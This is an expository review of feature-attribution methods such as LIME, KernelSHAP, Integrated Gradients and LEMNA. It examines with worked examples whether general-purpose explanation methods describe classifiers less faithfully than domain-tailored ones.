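# General-purpose and domain-tailored explanations of AI models: does generality cost fidelity?

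## General-purpose methods, tailored methods and the meaning of fidelity

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, for instance computer files into malicious and harmless ones. Most classifiers now learn from examples. The larger ones have millions of numerical parameters, and reading them reveals almost nothing about why a particular file was classified as malicious. Explanation methods try to show why. A common kind produces an attribution, which gives each feature of the input a score for how much it contributed to one prediction.

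Some of these methods work unchanged on photographs, medical records and program code. They are general-purpose. In a tailored method, a designer has fitted the sampling, the feature units or the form of the explanation to one domain or task. The question is whether general-purpose methods pay for their breadth with lower fidelity, that is, with a less accurate account of what the model actually does. (Faithfulness is another word for the same thing.)

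Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) made an early comparison in computer security. In *LEMNA*, they trained a neural network to detect malicious PDF files from 135 yes-or-no features, such as whether a file contains JavaScript markers. The network classified 98.64% of the test files correctly. They then explained its predictions with LIME, a popular general-purpose method, and with LEMNA, their own method for security software. Both build a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one near a given input. The root mean square error between the surrogate's output and the network's output probability was 0.1178 for LIME and 0.0264 for LEMNA.

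The gap was wider for a second network, which finds where functions begin in compiled code. Across four versions of this network, LIME's error was between 0.15 and 0.18 and LEMNA's was between 0.01 and 0.02. Given the bytes 90 90 90 90 83 ec 4c, the network put the start of a function at 83, with probability 0.99, and LEMNA marked the 90 just before it as the main reason. That makes sense to a reverse engineer, because compilers often pad the space before a function with the byte 90, an instruction that does nothing.

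A year later, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, ran both methods and four others on four security systems, including a rebuilt version of the same PDF detector. This time, the best methods overall were Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, neither of which is specific to security. Whether the two studies conflict depends on what each method computes and what each team meant by a good explanation.

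### How LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients work

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain a prediction of any classifier at all, using nothing but the classifier's outputs. It begins by dividing the input $x$ into pieces that can be present or absent. For a text these are words, for an image they are patches of similar pixels (superpixels), and for the PDF files they are the features with value 1. LIME then makes hundreds or thousands of altered copies, each time switching off a random selection of the pieces, and runs the classifier $f$ on every copy. Copies close to the original count for more. A copy $z$ at distance $D(x,z)$ from it gets the weight

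$$\pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets how wide a neighbourhood the explanation covers. Last comes the surrogate, a linear model $g(z')=w\cdot z'$, in which $z'$ is a string of ones and zeros recording which pieces the copy kept. LIME looks for the coefficients $w$ that minimise

$$\sum \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

while allowing at most $K$ of them to differ from zero, so that a person can read the result. Those coefficients are the attributions.

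Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out two ways this can fail. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, no selection of patches can express that, since the tint is in all of them. And if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no linear surrogate that fits. The choice of neighbourhood can also cause problems. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, recommends LIME for quick explanations of single cases but warns that it may pick up noise if its settings are poorly chosen.

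Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's weighting is a rule of thumb. They turned instead to the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features and the payoff is the prediction. Suppose someone reveals the features of an input one at a time, in random order, and notes how far the expected output moves when feature $i$ appears. The average of that movement over all possible orders is the feature's Shapley value:

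$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

$F$ is the set of all $M$ features, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among explanations that add up one score per feature, only this one has three properties: the scores and a constant base value sum to the model's output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before.

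For the 135 PDF features the sum would have more than $10^{40}$ terms. KernelSHAP gets round this with a second theorem: a regression like LIME's returns exactly the Shapley values if a copy that keeps $k$ of the $M$ features gets the weight

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}.$$

With four features, a copy that keeps one or three of them has weight 1/4, and a copy that keeps two has weight 1/8. In practice, KernelSHAP estimates the result by running the regression on a sample of copies. Computing $v(S)$ properly requires giving the unknown features values that go together with the known ones, but KernelSHAP usually fills them in as though all features were independent. LIME does something similar, and *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that both methods run the model on inputs that need not resemble real data. Guo and colleagues also tried SHAP on their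 two security tasks and found it very slow and less accurate than LIME.

Integrated Gradients takes a different route. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly, and for a neural network a computer can work it out exactly from the network's weights. The gradient at the input itself is a poor attribution, however. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is responsible for the whole output. Their remedy is to start from a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for "feature absent" (a black image, say), move in a straight line to the actual input, and add up the gradients on the way:

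$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Between 20 and 300 steps along the line are usually enough. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. The user chooses the baseline. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) calls this choice an open research question for which people rely on rules of thumb from their own domain, so even this method draws on a little domain knowledge.

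Two sound general-purpose methods can give different answers even about a fully known function. For $F=\min(x_1,x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit, because $x_1$ is the smaller number along the straight line from baseline to input. Under the Shapley value, the output rises only when the second feature is added, whichever that is, so each feature gets half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. Axioms do not settle it, because each method has its own. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report counterexamples to the original claims that Integrated Gradients is unique, then provide four other sets of axioms that do single it out within a class of methods.

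The three methods are closely related. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviews a result showing that these three methods and five others all approximate the model near an input with a simpler function, or surrogate, and differ only in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. LEMNA differs from LIME in the surrogate itself, fitting a mixture of linear models instead of one, with a penalty (the fused lasso) that pushes neighbouring features towards equal weights.

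### What "general" can mean

The original argument for general methods was mostly practical. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, wanted developers to be free to use the most accurate model available, however complicated, and to replace it later without retraining everyone who reads the explanations. A method that needs only a model's outputs, which they called model-agnostic, allows that. It also lets people compare models. For example, they explained how two sentiment classifiers judged the sentence "This is not bad." One was a simple model that counts words, and the other was a neural network that reads sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). Both explanations were bar charts over the same few words. The neural network's chart showed both "not" and "bad" as positive, because only the pair makes the sentence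 favourable.

Access also matters, because an auditor who examines a commercial service over the internet sees only its outputs, as Warnecke and colleagues note. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that some domains require exact explanations for legal or ethical reasons, and that a black box may be unacceptable there.

The discussion so far concerns generality across model types. A method can also be general across data types or across the questions a user may ask, and being general in one of these senses does not make it general in the others. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (Ras, van Gerven and Haselager, 2018) uses "generalizability" for the range of network architectures a method can handle and "explanatory power" for the range of questions it can answer, and lists both separately from fidelity.

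| Method | What it needs from the model | What data it takes | What it tells the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | outputs | anything that divides into removable pieces | which pieces raised or lowered one prediction |
| KernelSHAP | outputs | any set of features, with background data | how far each feature moved one prediction from the average |
| Integrated Gradients | gradients | numerical inputs with a sensible baseline | how far each feature moved one prediction from the baseline's |
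| LEMNA | outputs | chiefly program code and other security data | which features mattered most for one prediction |
| CFGExplainer | internal node embeddings | control-flow graphs of programs | which parts of a program mattered for one prediction |

Integrated Gradients is a white-box method, one that uses a model's gradients, weights or activations. It needs gradients, which a random forest lacks, so it is not model-agnostic. It is still general-purpose, since Sundararajan and colleagues applied it unchanged to image, text and chemistry networks. LEMNA, by contrast, is model-agnostic but designed for one domain.

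The literature often conflates these senses. CFGExplainer works on control-flow graphs, which map the paths a program's execution can take, and it trains its surrogate on the classifier's internal representation of the graph. Yet *Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection* (2026) describes it as model-agnostic. Generality is also a matter of degree. *Transparent Malware Detection With Granular Assembly Flow Explainability via Graph Neural Networks* (2026) mentions a comparison of CFGExplainer with GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX. Those three handle many kinds of graphs, so they are general compared with CFGExplainer but tailored compared with LIME.

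This confusion affects how results should be interpreted. When Guo and colleagues compared LEMNA with LIME, both methods used only the model's outputs, so the difference lay in the design of the surrogate. When Warnecke and colleagues compared LEMNA with Integrated Gradients, the methods differed in both generality and access, since Integrated Gradients also used the network's internals. It may have performed better more because of that access than because of its generality.

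A method can also be tailored without changing its algorithm. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) reports an experiment on scanned documents that kept LIME the same but replaced ordinary superpixels with regions that follow the document's structure. The explanations became more faithful and helped to show that the classifier was relying on identification codes on the documents, which the superpixel version often hid. LIME with those regions is arguably a tailored method, even though its mathematics is general.

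Every method in the table answers a narrow range of questions, because each explains one prediction at a time. Ras and colleagues list people with different needs, including engineers who want to know how a training setting affects performance and people who suspect that race influenced a decision about them. An attribution can help at most the second group, and only if race is among the features.

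### Fidelity, plausibility, stability and usefulness

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines fidelity as an explanation's ability to capture the model's true decision process. Ras and colleagues define it as agreement with the model's mapping from inputs to outputs. An explanation can satisfy the second definition and fail the first. Suppose two features always occur together and the model uses only one of them. A surrogate that puts all its weight on the other feature will match the model's every output but identify the wrong feature as the one the model uses.

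Some published scores have this problem. *UNAD+* (2026), a study of network intrusion detection, reports fidelity above 99%, which is the rate at which a surrogate reproduces a random forest's verdicts. That is good evidence that the surrogate matches the forest's outputs, but weaker evidence that it shows how the forest reached them. The errors of 0.1178 and 0.0264 in the PDF experiment also compare outputs. LEMNA has a further problem, because its error is measured for the whole mixture of linear models, while the explanation shows the weights of only one of them.

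Ideally, researchers would check whether an explanation names the decision features, which are the properties of the input that alter the model's output when changed. They approach this with removal tests, which delete the top-ranked features and measure how the output changes, and with planted-feature tests, which use models whose decision features the experimenter put there.

Plausibility, unlike fidelity, is how well an explanation matches people's expectations or domain knowledge. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) takes the distinction from Jacovi and Goldberg and warns that in law, an explanation may suggest principled reasoning while the model follows a biased pattern. In malware detection, an explanation can be faithful but implausible. Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, trained detectors on six different mixtures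 of Windows programs, with 8,792 files in each, and used a surrogate decision tree to rank the features. By their count, 85–90% of the top features had nothing to do with malicious behaviour. These features were traces of packing (compressing or encrypting a program file), file metadata and fragments of text. All the malware in these mixtures was packed, so a detector had some reason to treat packing as a sign of malware. A faithful explanation of such a detector would look wrong to any malware analyst even though it described the detector accurately.

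*Behavior-Centric Malware Classification with Fine-Grained Malicious Logic Localization* (2026) criticises CFGExplainer because, if a network misclassifies a program due to a harmless trace left by the compiler, CFGExplainer will highlight the trace. This is a fair complaint about its usefulness for locating malicious code, but a faithful explanation should highlight the trace, since the network used it. Favourable evidence needs the same caution. Guo and colleagues showed that LEMNA's explanations often match the rules of thumb of reverse engineers, and Lundberg and Lee cited user studies in which SHAP agreed better with human intuition. Both findings are evidence of plausibility, and they are evidence of fidelity only if the model itself reasons as those people do.

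Stability means that an explanation does not change without reason, either between two runs on the same input or between two nearly identical inputs. LIME can give different explanations for the same input because it samples at random. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) lists stability, fidelity, brevity and speed as separate requirements, and its classifier always returns the same explanation for the same file. That is convenient for an analyst, but it does not show that the explanation is faithful, since a method that gave every file the same arbitrary list of features would also be perfectly stable. Subhash and colleagues found that what some papers call robustness, others call stability or even fidelity.

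How useful an explanation is depends on who uses it, because different users can tolerate different failures of fidelity. A loan applicant needs every feature the explanation lists to be one that would change the decision. Subhash and colleagues suggest that a scientist looking for new protein interactions can accept some false leads, as long as the list leaves nothing out.

### A strong and a weak form of the claim

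The strong form of the claim is that, for any task, a general-purpose method describes the model less accurately than a tailored one. A single fair comparison with the opposite result would refute this. The study by Warnecke and colleagues seems to be one, since Integrated Gradients outperformed LEMNA in the domain LEMNA was designed for. A defender of the claim can reply that Integrated Gradients did better because it uses the model's gradients, which LEMNA does not. That seems reasonable, but it limits the claim to methods with equal access to the model.

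The defender might also say that somebody could always build a better tailored method. This is trivially true, because the designer of a tailored method can copy the general one and improve on it, so the best possible tailored method is never worse than the general one. No experiment bears on that claim, so the claim worth testing is about methods that people have actually built.

Under the weak form of the claim, a general-purpose method loses fidelity when its assumptions do not fit the domain. LIME assumes that a linear model fits near the input, KernelSHAP in its usual form assumes independent features, and Integrated Gradients needs a baseline that represents absence. It would count against the weak form if a general-purpose method did as well as a tailored one even though its assumptions plainly failed. It would also count against it if the tailored method won by just as much where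 the assumptions held, because the mismatch would then not be the cause. Either result is informative only if researchers specify the mismatch before they see the scores, since afterwards they can always find some assumption to blame.

Guo and colleagues did name in advance the assumptions they expected to fail. They argued that security classifiers violate both local linearity and independence. Bytes of code depend heavily on their neighbours, and the PDF features much less, so they set a tight fused lasso constraint for code and one so loose for PDFs that it can have had little effect. LEMNA's error was smaller than LIME's by a factor of about 4.5 on the PDFs and by factors of roughly 8 to 17 on code. This fits the weak form, which predicts a larger gap where both assumptions fail. The support is thin, though, because the two tasks also used different kinds of network, and a mixture of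 six linear models is a more flexible surrogate than a single one on any data. Some of LEMNA's advantage may therefore have nothing to do with security. A cleaner test would keep the surrogate's flexibility fixed and vary only the part that encodes knowledge about code.

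## How a general method can lose information about a task

Domain knowledge can shape four parts of an explanation method: the form of the summary, the pieces of the input that the method scores, the altered inputs on which it runs the model, and the comparison on which the scores are based. A general-purpose method needs defaults for all four, and each default can lose information. The summary may be too simple to capture how the model combines features. The pieces may be too small, as when a method scores single nucleotides (letters of DNA) but the model responds to whole motifs (short functional patterns). The altered inputs may be impossible in the domain, and the comparison may not be the one the user had in mind.

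Designing a tailored method still requires choosing assumptions. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed attribution methods and concluded that none is free of assumptions. The case for tailoring is that a designer who knows the domain can pick assumptions that hold there.

### AND, OR and identical scores

Take two models with two features each, where every feature is 0 or 1. The AND model outputs 1 only if both features are 1. The OR model outputs 1 if at least one feature is 1. The input is (1,1) and the baseline is (0,0).

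To calculate Shapley values, we reveal the features one at a time in both possible orders and average each feature's contribution. Under AND, the first feature leaves the output at 0 and the second raises it to 1, so the second gets all the credit. Each feature comes second in one of the two orders, so each averages 0.5. Under OR, the first feature raises the output to 1 and the second adds nothing, so the first gets all the credit, and each feature again averages 0.5.

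The two models have the same attributions but behave differently. Deleting one feature drops the AND model's output to 0, while the OR model's output stays at 1. Someone who wants to reverse the outcome has to change one feature for the AND model and both for the OR model.

Integrated Gradients has the same problem. Write AND as $x_1x_2$ and OR as $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$, so that gradients exist. The score of each feature is then

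$$\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha=\tfrac12 \quad\text{for AND,}\qquad \int_0^1(1-\alpha)\,d\alpha=\tfrac12\quad\text{for OR.}$$

LIME's result depends on the neighbourhood. Suppose LIME fits a constant and two coefficients. If all four copies of the input count equally, both models get coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5, and only the constant differs (−0.25 for AND, 0.25 for OR). As the neighbourhood narrows, the copies that lack one feature increasingly outweigh the copy that lacks both, and the coefficients move towards (1,1) for AND and (0,0) for OR. The coefficients then distinguish the two models, but those for OR imply that neither feature matters.

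The scores conflate necessity and sufficiency. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures necessity by changing a feature and checking whether the output can flip, and sufficiency by holding the feature fixed while the others vary. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) defines both as probabilities. Its definitions give the following results if the four possible inputs are equally likely.

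| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Output after deleting one feature | 0 | 1 |
| Sufficiency: chance of output 1 when $x_1=1$ | 1/2 | 1 |
| Necessity: chance of $x_1=1$ when the output is 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

Watson and colleagues show that a Shapley value is an average gain in sufficiency, which explains why it leaves out necessity. Their algorithm lists the smallest sets of features that are sufficient for the output, which are the pair for AND and either feature alone for OR. It works on any classifier, so a general method can avoid this particular loss, although searching through sets of features takes a lot of computation when there are many features.

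The example also affects how to interpret fidelity tests. A test that removes one top-ranked feature would rate the scores 0.5 and 0.5 as good for AND but bad for OR. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) treats Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets as two different kinds of correct explanation. It warns that studies that score both against a single list of "true" features risk suggesting that only one correct explanation exists.

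The same problem arises in larger models. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) builds on a proof that a sum of AND and OR interactions can reproduce any model's outputs on masked copies of an input, and shows that the Shapley value divides each AND interaction equally among its input variables. This can give odd results. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) considers a model that multiplies $d$ independent features, each with mean zero. Every feature gets exactly $1/d$ of the output, even if one has a far larger value than the rest.

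A feature's effects can also cancel out when it interacts with another feature. *Shapley Residuals*, by Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, gives the example of an admissions rule $f(g,d)=g+d-2gd$, where $g$ is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, $d$ is −1 or 1 for the department, and a positive result means admission. A woman who applies to department 1 gets 0 and is rejected, while a man who applies there gets 2 and is admitted. But if both features average zero and are independent, the woman's explanation gives gender a score of 0, because revealing gender first raises the expected output by 1, revealing it after the department lowers the output by 1, and the score is the average of the two. The paper proposes also reporting a residual, which is zero only when a feature does not interact with others.

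Another remedy is to score groups of features together. For the function $x_1+2x_2x_3$ at (1,1,1), all three Shapley values are 1, although a small change in $x_2$ or $x_3$ moves the output twice as far as the same change in $x_1$. *Shapley Sets* (2023) proposes a general method that gives $x_2$ and $x_3$ one joint score. Domain knowledge starts to help when there are too many possible groups to report. The 135 PDF features in Guo and colleagues' experiment form 9,045 pairs, too many for anyone to read. An expert on PDF files could choose which pairs to include.

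### Pieces of the wrong size

Suppose a heart monitor raises an alarm when at least five of ten consecutive readings are high, and in one recording all ten are. Deleting any single reading leaves nine high ones and the alarm stays on, so a method that deletes readings one at a time gives each a score of zero. Shapley values divide the credit correctly, giving each reading 0.1, but these scores are easy to overlook among hundreds of other small ones. If the method treats the ten readings as one segment, the segment gets a score of 1. Similarly, if a DNA model detects a motif only when all six letters are present, each letter gets a Shapley value of 1/6, and a LIME explanation limited to three features would show half the motif.

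The choice of pieces can also change how credit is divided between them. Suppose a model needs features A and B together, and the data contain a third feature, C, that is an exact copy of B. If the pieces are A and B, each gets 1/2 of the credit. If C is also included, and B counts as known whenever C is known, A gets 2/3 and B and C get 1/6 each, because A completes the combination unless it comes first in the order. The credit changes even though the model's behaviour on real data does not. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, who derived the general formula, point out that two fairness audits of the same model could disagree for this reason alone.

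Shi, Du and Fan (2020), in *An Extension of LIME with Improvement of Interpretability and Fidelity*, tried to improve the pieces that LIME samples. Their method, LEDSNA, switches neighbouring superpixels on and off together instead of independently, and does the same with words that depend on each other in a sentence. They tested it on a program that judges the sentiment of Chinese text, using 1,000 texts. LEDSNA's error was smaller than LIME's for 95% of the texts, and its surrogate reproduced more of the variation in the program's outputs for 98.4%. However, they also replaced the linear surrogate with one that can fit curves, which would probably have reduced the error with any pieces. The experiment on scanned documents described earlier is better evidence because it changed only the regions.

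### Impossible inputs

Computers exchange data using protocols such as TCP, and some flags exist only in TCP. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a rule for valid inputs: if the protocol is not TCP, every TCP-only flag must be 0. One intrusion detector might raise an alarm if the protocol is TCP and a TCP-only flag is set, while another might check only the same flag.

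| Protocol is TCP | Flag | Can it occur? | Output of "TCP and flag" | Output of "flag" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | no | 0 | 1 |

The two detectors give the same output for every packet that can occur, but their Shapley values differ for the alarm at (1,1) with baseline (0,0). "TCP and flag" is the AND model again, so the protocol and the flag each get 0.5. In the "flag" detector, the flag raises the output from 0 to 1 in either order and the protocol has no effect, so the protocol gets 0 and the flag gets 1. The whole difference comes from the last row of the table, which describes a packet that cannot exist but enters the calculation when the flag comes first and the protocol is still at its baseline.

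Integrated Gradients also evaluates the model on invalid inputs, since its straight-line path runs through points such as (0.5, 0.5), where the flag is half set. The same problem occurs in other kinds of data. If one column of a dataset is the product of two others, a method that varies the columns separately will almost always break that relation, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues note. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021) give another example in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*. When the data points form a ring, KernelSHAP combines one point's horizontal position with another's vertical position, and so runs the model where there are no data.

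In *Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation*, Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2020) built 2,000 random trees, attached either cycles or cliques (groups of nodes that all connect to each other), and trained a neural network to tell the two kinds of graph apart. The network was right 99% of the time. Occlusion, a method that deletes one part of the input at a time, picked out an edge in one graph that belonged to no clique. Deleting that edge split the graph in two, and the network had been trained only on connected graphs. Their method, CoGE, avoids this problem by comparing a graph with real graphs of the same class and of the other class. It put 99% of clique edges and 78% of cycle edges at the top of its rankings, compared with 86% and 39% for occlusion and 58% and 41% for random guessing.

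A low score on cycle edges may not show that occlusion was unfaithful. The scoring treats those edges as the right answer, but a network that only has to separate cycles from cliques could label a graph "cycle" whenever it finds no clique.

### True to the model or true to the data?

One can object that no information is lost here. The two detectors are different programs, and one of them ignores the protocol. The only way to learn this from their outputs is to run them on the impossible packet. If fidelity means describing the decision process accurately, then (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) are both correct, and a method that gave the two detectors the same explanation would lose information.

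*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gave this dispute its usual name. The dispute is about how a method fills in the features that it treats as unknown. For interventional Shapley values, the method draws these features without regard to the known ones, which can produce impossible combinations. For observational values, it draws them only from cases that match the known features. Suppose half of all connections use TCP and half of those have the flag set. The observational values for both detectors are then 0.125 for the protocol and 0.625 for the flag. (They add up to 0.75 because they are measured from the average output, 0.25, instead of from 0.) The protocol therefore gets some credit even in the detector that never uses it, because knowing that a connection uses TCP makes a set flag more likely.

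The same thing happens with real data. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input. It received no credit under interventional values, but it did under observational ones because it is correlated with waist size and other inputs. They see this as useful because a model may still rely on a sensitive feature through its correlates after someone removes the feature itself.

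They concluded that the choice depends on the application, and supported this with two experiments. In the first, they ranked the features behind loan applicants' predicted risk of default and reset the top ones to their averages, one after another. Resetting them in the order given by the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. In the second, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a sparse linear model. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes.

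Neither experiment settles the question about fidelity. For a linear model, a feature's interventional value equals the change in output when the feature is returned to its average. The loan test measured that same change, so its result was close to certain in advance. The gene test measured how well a ranking finds real causes. A sparse model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others, so giving the others credit is useful for biology but misdescribes the model. Chen and colleagues got a similar improvement by fitting a less sparse model and keeping the interventional values, which took seconds instead of six hours.

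A general method can mislead when it tests a model on inputs unlike its training data. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argue that the model's outputs on such inputs are extrapolations, which may have nothing to do with what it learned. Developers can also manipulate these outputs deliberately. The same paper describes work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on real inputs but behaved differently on the unusual inputs that KernelSHAP generates, so its explanations made the models look fair. Such an explanation reflects the function as a whole but misleads readers about the model's decisions on real inputs.

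This reply seems right when the user wants to understand decisions about real cases and the invalid inputs cannot occur. It is weaker in security, where an attacker may deliberately send malformed packets and the detector's response to them matters. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as a source of controversy.

Requiring valid inputs also does not determine a unique explanation. El-Mahmoud and colleagues repair each altered copy before running the model, which in this example would reset the flag to 0 whenever the protocol is not TCP. The impossible packet becomes (0,0), both detectors output 0 on it, and both get (0.5, 0.5). Another option is to allow only the order in which the protocol comes before the flag, so that the impossible packet never arises. Both detectors then get (0, 1). The observational values follow the same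 rule and give a third explanation. All three methods treat the two detectors alike because, as El-Mahmoud and colleagues proved, a method confined to valid inputs cannot distinguish models that give it the same information on those inputs.

### The wrong comparison

Every attribution explains the difference between a model's output for an input and its output for a baseline, so its meaning depends on the baseline. For the product $x_1x_2$ at (1,1), Integrated Gradients gives different, correct attributions for different baselines. With baseline (0,0), it gives (0.5, 0.5). Sarpong and Commey show that with baseline (1,0) it gives (0, 1), because only $x_2$ differs from the baseline.

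SHAP in its usual form compares a prediction with the average prediction, which may not correspond to a real case. Users often want a different comparison. Watson and colleagues suggest, for example, that a loan applicant probably cares less about why their credit score has its exact value than about why it is below a threshold such as 700.

Comparing with the average can also mislead someone who wants to act on the explanation. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues give the example of a score of $2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1. A person with $x=1$ scores 2 and the average score is 0, so the Shapley value of $x$ is 2. This person might conclude that raising $x$ further would help, but 2 is the highest possible score, and any change to $x$ would lower it.

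Even methods with "local" in their names can miss how a model behaves close to the input. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues built a model whose output switches from $-x_2^2$ to $2x_2^2$ as $x_1$ passes zero. One would expect $x_1$ to matter most near zero, where a small change can switch the output. But with $x_2$ fixed, SHAP and LIME gave $x_1$ a constant score on each side of zero, regardless of its distance from zero. Their alternative method draws its comparison cases from near the input, and its score for $x_1$ shrinks as $x_1$ moves away from zero.

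This is the weakest of the four arguments that generality reduces fidelity, because the scores in these examples describe the model accurately. The mistake occurs when a reader uses them to answer a different question. This loss is also the easiest to repair, since many general methods let the user choose the baseline. For intrusion detection, El-Mahmoud and colleagues gave SHAP a background of harmless traffic, so that the scores explain why a connection looks different from normal ones.

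### How tailoring can hide a shortcut

A tailored method can also lose information when a model has learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has little to do with the task. Mohammed and Zhang's malware detectors, for example, relied heavily on traces of packing. Suppose an analyst had explained them with a method that scores only a program's actions, such as opening files or contacting servers, on the grounds that behaviour defines malware. The method would have left out the influence of packing or assigned it to actions that packed programs tend to share, and the result would still have looked sensible to any malware analyst.

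Rules about valid inputs carry a similar risk if they are wrong about the data. For example, a faulty traffic generator might leave the TCP flag set in some attack records that do not use TCP, and a detector might learn to raise an alarm at exactly this combination. Ordinary Shapley values with baseline (0,0) would give the flag full credit. A method that repairs every copy would reset the flag each time, so the detector would always output 0 and every feature would get a score of zero. The rule, meant to keep invalid inputs out of the explanation, would hide the invalid combination that the detector had learned to recognize.

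Building in knowledge of how the input divides into pieces is safer than building in assumptions about which pieces should matter. In the scanned-document experiment, the tailored regions exposed the classifier's reliance on identification codes, presumably because the codes were among the regions that could receive a score. CoGE, which is designed for graphs but uses no knowledge of chemistry, gave a similar result on a model that predicts whether molecules cause mutations. Faber and colleagues report that it highlighted the NO₂ group, a known cause of mutations, and a nearby carbon atom next to an oxygen atom. NO₂ also occurred in a few harmless molecules, but the two structures occurred together only in harmful ones. A method restricted to chemical groups already known to be toxic would have highlighted only NO₂.

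Users may not notice such an omission, because they have no reason to look further when an explanation matches their expectations. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues describe a field study of a company's data science team in which managers declared a model useful as soon as they saw that some of its top features matched their business intuition. Users can partly guard against this by checking whether the scores add up to the output they are supposed to explain. It would catch the case of the faulty traffic generator, where the scores add up to zero while the detector is raising an alarm. But it would not catch a method that had spread the credit for packing over a program's actions, because those scores could still add up to the output. Running a general-purpose method on the same file might reveal that error, because packing would be among the features it could score.

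## What has been proved about the limits of general methods

The examples so far show that a general-purpose method can lose information about a model, but not that it has to. Several theorems published since 2022 set firmer limits, but none of them compares general methods with tailored ones. Whether they show that generality reduces fidelity therefore depends on which methods meet their assumptions.

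### Eight methods, one calculation

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved the result mentioned earlier, that LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and five other methods all approximate the model near an input. They call this calculation local function approximation. Each method changes the input $x_0$ in many random ways and looks for the simple model $g$ that best agrees with the classifier $f$ on the results:

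$$g^*=\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mathcal Z}\ \ell(f,g,x_0,\xi).$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input, and the neighbourhood $\mathcal Z$ is the distribution from which the method draws $\xi$. $\mathcal G$ is the set of simple models allowed, which is the set of linear models for all eight methods, and $\ell$ measures the disagreement between $f$ and $g$. The table lists each method's neighbourhood and what $g$ must match.

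| Method | How it changes the input | What the linear model must match |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | switches off random features, giving more weight to copies near the original | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | switches off random features, with Shapley weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | switches off one feature at a time | changes in output |
| C-LIME | adds random noise | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | adds random noise | gradients |
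| Plain gradient | adds noise that shrinks towards zero | gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | multiplies the whole input by a random number between 0 and 1 | gradients |
| Gradient × input | multiplies the whole input by a number close to 1 | gradients |

The proof for Integrated Gradients is short, although the method looks unlike the others. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, and the constant that minimizes squared error to a varying quantity is that quantity's average. The best linear model's gradient is therefore the average gradient along the line from zero to the input. Multiplying this average by the input gives the Integrated Gradients formula with a baseline of zero.

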